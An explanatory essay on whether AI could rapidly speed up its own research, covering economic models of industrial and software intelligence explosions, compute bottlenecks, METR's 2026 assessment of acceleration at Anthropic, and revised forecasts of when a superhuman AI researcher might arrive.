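Laboratories and factories also take time to build, and today industry can't expand much faster than its supply of workers. Robots could remove this limit by building factories that build more robots, which Forethought, a research organisation, calls an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and finally they build products atom by atom.

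Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Such a pace could not last long, because a year of weekly doublings would multiply output about 4.5 quadrillion times.

Binder estimates slower growth, using economic data. He starts with US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment and buildings each one uses. He then replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce. Finally, he uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries can grow together without running out of what they need from one another.

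As a result, physical output could double about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would take longer but still well under two years. If half of output went to people instead of to new capacity, doubling would take 20 months. People now consume about four fifths of output, and much of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be of little use because nobody would be available to work in them.

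Growth would start slowly because robots and the machines that make them are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. So even on his assumptions, AGI in 2030 would not mean an economy transformed by robots in 2031.

Brooks would find even that timetable far too fast. He writes that a technology takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to spread widely enough to reshape the world's economy. Binder replies that AI workers would arrive more like skilled labourers than like a new kind of vehicle. He has a point, because a robot that can do a person's job fits into a factory that already exists. But his reply assumes robots that can do the job, which is what Brooks doubts. The tables show how fast an economy could grow with such robots, but not when anyone will be able to build them.

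Binder has good answers to some other objections:

- **Tasks that only people can do.** If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can take it over. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.
- **Raw materials.** Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double roughly every two years.
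- **Regulation.** One country's ban would move the factories elsewhere, and the countries that allowed them would grow much richer. Binder's interview with Forethought presents roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

His answer on regulation is the weakest of these because it assumes governments could not agree on limits and enforce them. Another problem is that industry averages can hide a single slow supplier. For example, the wait for large gas turbines is already longer than the whole economy would take to double in his model. More turbine factories would shorten that wait, but they would have to be built first.

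Industrial growth of this kind begins only after AGI, so it can't make AGI arrive sooner. It could affect the intelligence explosion if that needs ever more chips, but probably not at the start. Sales of AI chips are already growing faster than Binder's automated economy would, because chip makers can draw workers, materials and electricity from other industries. Robots would make a difference later, once AI used so much of the economy's resources that its supply of chips could grow only as fast as the economy did.

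## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up its own research

Robots and factories would matter much less in a software-only intelligence explosion, where AI systems keep improving the algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Suppose a company has AI that can do its researchers' work, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. The copies find a method that halves the computation each of them needs. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, which find the next improvement sooner. They can also use the better methods to train a more capable model. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the top researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits", so even a few thousand copies would be an enormous addition.

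Using AI to speed up AI research could fail if finding improvements gets harder more quickly than the number of researchers grows. It could also fail because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and having more researchers doesn't produce more chips.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In Davidson's analysis, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose people have put 1,000 researcher-years into a field so far, and another 1,000 would double the efficiency of its software. Then r is 1. The next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, because the total has to double again, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do the work, so it takes as long as the last one. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1, because the next doubling then takes less than twice the work, and slows if r is less than 1.

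This table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months, twice as many copies do twice as much research, and experiments are no constraint:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 1.7 years |

The last two rows use published estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes an earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which found that values above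 1 were possible but the evidence was mixed. The estimates are also less independent than they look. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) acknowledges that it and an earlier paper from Forethought draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues published in 2024.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain r is. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The paper assumes that each triples every year, so r is 1, exactly on the boundary. But Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1, and its 80% interval, from twofold to fiftyfold, would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. Thorstad's objection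 that good ideas become harder to find is therefore still open for AI research.

Another problem with the historical record is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so nobody can easily tell how much of the progress they would have made with more researchers alone.

### The ceiling that experiments could impose

AI research is largely empirical. Researchers test ideas for better training methods on models, and most of the ideas don't help. Each test uses experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train the final model. AI systems that do research also need computing power to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

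Economists describe such situations with a formula for constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and R is the resulting research effort. All three equal 1 today. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and p describes how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − p). If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, p is negative and the scarcer input limits R.

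Suppose that compute stays at 1, a is 0.5 and p is −1. Nine times as much labour gives R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/9) = 1.8. Unlimited labour makes the second term vanish, which leaves 1 / 0.5 = 2. Research could then never go more than twice as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were and however fast they thought. Less negative values of p give much higher ceilings:

| p | Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
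|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson's note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quotes Epoch AI's argument that computing power would be a binding limit. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to p of about −0.4. It concluded that a software-only explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

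Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI got that figure, but one way to reach it is to use r. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. Suppose that unlimited AI labour arrives tomorrow and research immediately goes 5.7 times as fast. After three doublings, the work is 5.7 times as hard, so progress returns to its old pace, with software only eight times as efficient. If p is −0.2, the acceleration lasts for six doublings, a 64-fold gain.

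Erdil and Besiroglu are the best-known sceptics. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a summary of an interview with them, reports that they expect transformative AI no earlier than 2045 and doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. They put more weight on growth in hardware and on other innovations that have to accompany AI. Besiroglu co-wrote the estimates of r that Davidson relies on, so the two sides seem to disagree more about whether labour can make up for scarce compute than about whether ideas get harder to find.

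### Whether factories are a good guide

Davidson and Daniel Eth think a software-only explosion is plausible. Davidson accepts that limited compute is the best objection to it, but thinks p for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. That is higher than nearly all the estimates from other industries, which he says range from −1.2 to −0.15.

One of Davidson's reasons is that economists typically estimate p from cases where the amount of labour per machine varies about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because businesses reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

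Davidson also notes that the economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey, eight human AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If they are right, better researchers alone could push progress past the 5.7-fold ceiling that the manufacturing figure implies. But the survey was small, and none of the respondents has seen such a situation.

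His claim that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible rests on similar judgements. He reached it by talking to AI researchers and listing what abundant labour could do, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

The ceilings in the table also depend on setting a at 0.5. A comment on Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes an imaginary world with our chips but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. Bob could apply the formula to his own situation and conclude that even billions of superintelligences could beat his pace only by some modest factor. That would be absurd, because Bob is so short of labour that a few thousand colleagues would help enormously. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if we know how short of compute or labour we already are.

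The ceiling depends heavily on a. If p is −0.4, the ceiling is about 316 when a is 0.1, 5.7 when a is 0.5, and 1.3 when a is 0.9. For a company that spends its money efficiently, a should equal compute's share of its research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the rest, a is about two-thirds, and the ceiling is 2.8 when p is −0.4 or 7.6 when p is −0.2. Davidson's equal weights therefore probably make the ceilings too high, although the salary estimate is from 2024 and covers more than experiments.

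### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests compute and labour can replace each other.

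The first model uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute sets no ceiling. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are tests close in size to a company's largest training run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

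The results differ because the price of an experiment depends on its size. If the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. In the first model, companies buy more computation as it gets cheaper. In the second, they keep paying for full-scale experiments even though the price has risen faster than wages, which suggests that they can't do without such experiments.

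If the second model is right, a software-only explosion is very unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that it could happen only if each improvement made later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which they find implausible.

The data are poor, however. *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, a forum version of the paper, says they rely on "a good amount of guesswork". The worst gap is in research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and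 colleagues cite gives a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

The first estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe all their robustness checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first model's elasticity fell to 0.89. At any value below 1, compute would set a ceiling, though at 0.89 the ceiling would be high. There are too few observations to tell whether the true elasticity is above or below 1.

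Davidson has a good argument against the second model. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If algorithmic progress required such experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some of that progress was a by-product of larger training runs, so a sceptic can reply that it would not have continued on a fixed stock of chips.

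### Getting more research out of the same chips

Running smaller experiments is the most obvious way around the limit, but it would work only if researchers could learn from ever smaller fractions of the largest run. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts full-size results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. As models grow, tests at a thousandth of full size grow too.

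Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and others only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their growing budgets gave them little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

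Researchers can also choose experiments better and stop hopeless ones early. Suppose one in ten tested ideas works, and better judgement raises that to one in two. The same compute then yields five times as many successes. The gain can't exceed tenfold, though, because at that point every tested idea works.

More efficient code saves compute in the same way and often has a similar limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which could cause a burst of growth that stalls once the neglected parts use most of the compute. If training splits its compute equally between two processes and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient,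 total compute use falls by slightly less than half.

Better algorithms matter more than better code because their gains have been much larger and apply to experiments as well. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics answer that companies will also train a better model, so experiments on the best model will use as much compute as before. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether researchers can find out how to build the next model by experimenting on models no more capable than the last one.

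Training also takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If training became twice as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it couldn't get the full benefit of both.

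After weighing all this, Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite the limits on compute. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in under a year without more hardware. That is far more than the 64-fold gain calculated above for p = −0.2 and r = 1.2, so it would require p to be closer to 0, r to be higher, or these ways around the limit to work very well.

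### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable. Scarce compute would make that gain smaller, so they can account for it without knowing p. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in chips or human researchers.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double the company's research effort for the next doubling to come just as quickly. They calculate that each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

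To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, less than the required 15%, which would have made them more than nine times as productive. The real gain is probably smaller than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' labour is only part of research.

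Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening. The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold and research inputs still triple, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the gain over those eight would be 19% per point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, notes that current evaluations don't establish how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research.

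In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam is more sceptical. He thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than twofold, but only because they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, those gains come to 2 to 4% per point, which would make the feedback roughly three and a half to seven times too weak. So Naam and Cunningham's team may differ mainly in how much they trust people's reports about their own productivity.

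Naam also doubts that AI is close to doing all the research. OpenAI's models completed without help only 86% of the internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. According to Anthropic's figures, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this separate bottleneck, the tasks that only humans can do. In its model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that need humans. The model explicitly leaves out limits on experiment compute.

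In a later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much research. In the experiments he reviews, more agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that more agents will bring more repetition, and links this to Allen's complexity brake. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents' gains also levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. These results concern current models, and Naam extrapolates far beyond the data when he extends his curves from about 100 agents to a billion. Davidson criticises the economists' estimates of p for the same reason.

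Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to apparently solving a famous open problem within about three years, partly through extraordinary persistence. The comparison gives some reason to expect AI to do well at the thinking part of research. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a better way to train a large model may require training one. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence against Naam, but Anthropic was also buying many more chips, so the acceleration doesn't test the software-only case.

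### What a limit would do while chip production grows

Companies will keep buying chips, although assuming a fixed stock is useful for finding out what software can do alone. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI could pay for its own chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does $20 of work in that hour, its owner has good reason to buy another. This loop is slower than the software one because somebody has to manufacture the chips, but it relieves the shortage of computing power for experiments.

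In the CES formula, doubling compute doubles the ceiling on research effort. Suppose, for illustration, that AI supplies unlimited research labour and experiment compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Research effort would then also grow 2.5-fold a year. If r is 1.2, methods would improve threefold a year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of the past rate. A binding compute limit therefore wouldn't stop progress, which would return to roughly its old pace after an initial burst.

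The burst would still bring later milestones forward. If training compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. At that rate, the eightfold gain at p = −0.4 equals about one year of ordinary progress, and the 64-fold gain at p = −0.2 equals about two. Someone who expects superintelligence ten years after AI takes over AI research should therefore expect it after eight or nine years if compute is a binding limit. If p is 0 or higher and r is well above 1, superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

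## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts revised after it

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much AI speeds up AI research, because AI companies keep the relevant data private. Anthropic let METR's staff work with some of its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from using AI in the work.

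METR saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on computing power, the efficiency of training methods, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to METR's description as reported by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### A steeper line on the capability index

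METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, from all the scores at once. In simple form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

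where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and k describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable numbers, as long as other models link their tests.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points, so this faster rise implies a much larger increase in annual compute growth. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now grow nearly 80-fold.

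The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic produced Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The new models make that argument hard to defend, but a few points at the end of a trend line strongly affect its slope, so the estimate could easily change again.

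METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. METR estimates that the acceleration is about twofold, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It limits the claim to well-specified tasks because the index consists mostly of work that is easy to check.

Another problem is the baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025. METR thinks this growth may have been unusually low, which would make any later period look fast. If a normal pace were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5. Other errors could mean the 1.9 is too low. METR's list of limitations, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

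### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other ordinary causes, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

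This explanation relies on somewhat convenient timing. The line has been about twice as steep for a whole year, but during that year AI supposedly went from causing a modest part of the acceleration to causing nearly all of it. For both to be true, whatever first caused the acceleration must have faded about as fast as AI's help increased. That could happen, since a breakthrough opens up easy improvements that researchers then use up. Anthropic gave a similar account in its August risk report. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it. Outsiders can't check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80%.

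Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the figure reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

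The acceleration METR measured comes mainly from people working faster with AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply to METR reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), understands METR to have concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, but for now Anthropic does not have the machine Good described, which designs its own successor.

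### What METR found on bottlenecks, and what it could not publish

METR had not expected this result. It had thought a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. After seeing Anthropic's data, it reported finding no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

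That finding bears directly on the dispute about experiment compute, but METR says it is not confident in the finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Twelve months is also a short period. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a year or two by taking a larger share of it, so compute could still become scarce in 2029 even if METR is right about 2027.

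Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Full publication might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

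METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but they give it access and free use of their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement from October that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports experts' worry that the companies choose who reviews them. It is hard to say which way that choice would bias this result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed, but the company's own published estimates had been lower than METR's.

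### Anthropic's changing account

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

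In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, across both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also said the public version understated the acceleration. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, which leaves open whether the pace had doubled.

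The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, so the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in summer matters little for a forecast. The choice of baseline matters more, because METR compares the current pace with a 19-month average, while the policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained pace, which is harder to double.

In an amendment to its stock-market prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not meet it, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

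Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. It also makes sense to count expectations, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for proof will notice an acceleration late, as Anthropic admits it has done before. But a determination based on expectations is only as reliable as the forecast behind it, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* adds that there is no evidence the company has built a system that can improve itself autonomously.

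McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks". By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of the new determination on the company's website.

### From twice the progress to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors and now works at METR, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. She took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in four steps:

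1. **Progress is twice as fast because of AI.** This takes METR's central estimate and attributes roughly all of the increase to AI.
2. **Methods improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** She assumes that AI speeds up only the methods and not the growth of training compute, so the methods have to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute.
3. **Research labour goes 4 to 9 times as far.** She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can replace each other to some extent, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With experiment compute on its old path, tripling research takes nine times the labour.
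4. **Today's figure is about 10.** She assumes that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to increase further just to maintain the new pace.

To illustrate the second step, suppose compute and methods used to contribute one unit of growth each. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, three times as many as before. If methods had originally supplied two thirds of the growth, they would only need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then widens the range to between two and three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

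She gives no exact calculation for the fourth step. As an illustration, suppose that the efficiency of methods used to triple each year and that each doubling takes twice as much research as the last (r = 1). After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, methods are 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and the next improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find. Keeping up that pace then takes about 3.8 times the normal research effort and about 14 times the normal labour. After a full year, it would take about 170 times the normal labour, an increase nobody at Anthropic claims. So if these assumptions are roughly right, AI can't have been driving the whole acceleration since October 2025, which fits METR's view that other causes were important at first.

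Cotra asks readers to imagine a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and who thinks, reads and does everything else faster. Having ten colleagues would help much less. She notes that her estimate agrees well with the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement is mild support at best, because the calculation is rough and METR puts almost no weight on the polls.

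The third step depends on how easily labour can replace compute. The next table repeats that step using the CES formula from the debate about experiment compute, with equal weight on labour and compute. Each entry is the increase in labour that would produce the required research speed.

| Research speed needed | p = 0 (Cotra) | p = −0.2 | p = −0.4 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | unlimited |
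| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 7.7 | 11 | impossible |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 22 | impossible |

If compute is a tighter limit than Cotra assumes, the researchers must have sped up even more than she thinks. At p = −1, the acceleration she infers could not have happened. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the lowest ceilings on research effort, provided Anthropic's experiment compute did not also start growing faster.

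Uncertainty about the first step affects the result more. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, if AI causes 80% of the increase, it makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If compute and methods contribute equally to progress, methods improve about 1.5 times as fast, and labour is only 2.2 times as productive. At the high end, 3, labour is about 18 times as productive. Cotra's 10 is a reasonable central figure, but METR's range is consistent with anything from AI as a helpful assistant to AI that transforms the company, even before the fourth step.

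She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2022 her median for AI that could take over AI research was about 2040, and the extrapolation isn't a new median. Her fourth step also contains a reason for caution. The faster methods improve, the more help researchers need to keep improving them at the same rate, so progress accelerates further only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of improving the methods.

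### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's report, the group behind *AI 2027* revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. One way to reach that figure is to start with METR's 1.9 and attribute 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, which gives 1.72. By this measure, actual progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

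The forecasters focus on the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen during 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

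This surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, its own model had given less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model's parameters and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to thezvi.

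To find new dates, they used several methods:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation follow their trend | late 2027 |
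| Each point on the capability index adds a steadily larger speed-up | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI had no meaningful effect a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the group regards them as conservative in that respect. The second depends on self-reports, which may be too high. Adding the condition that AI's effect was only 1.2-fold in May 2026 makes the full model's date later, because the speed-up grows more slowly than usual in the futures that meet this condition.

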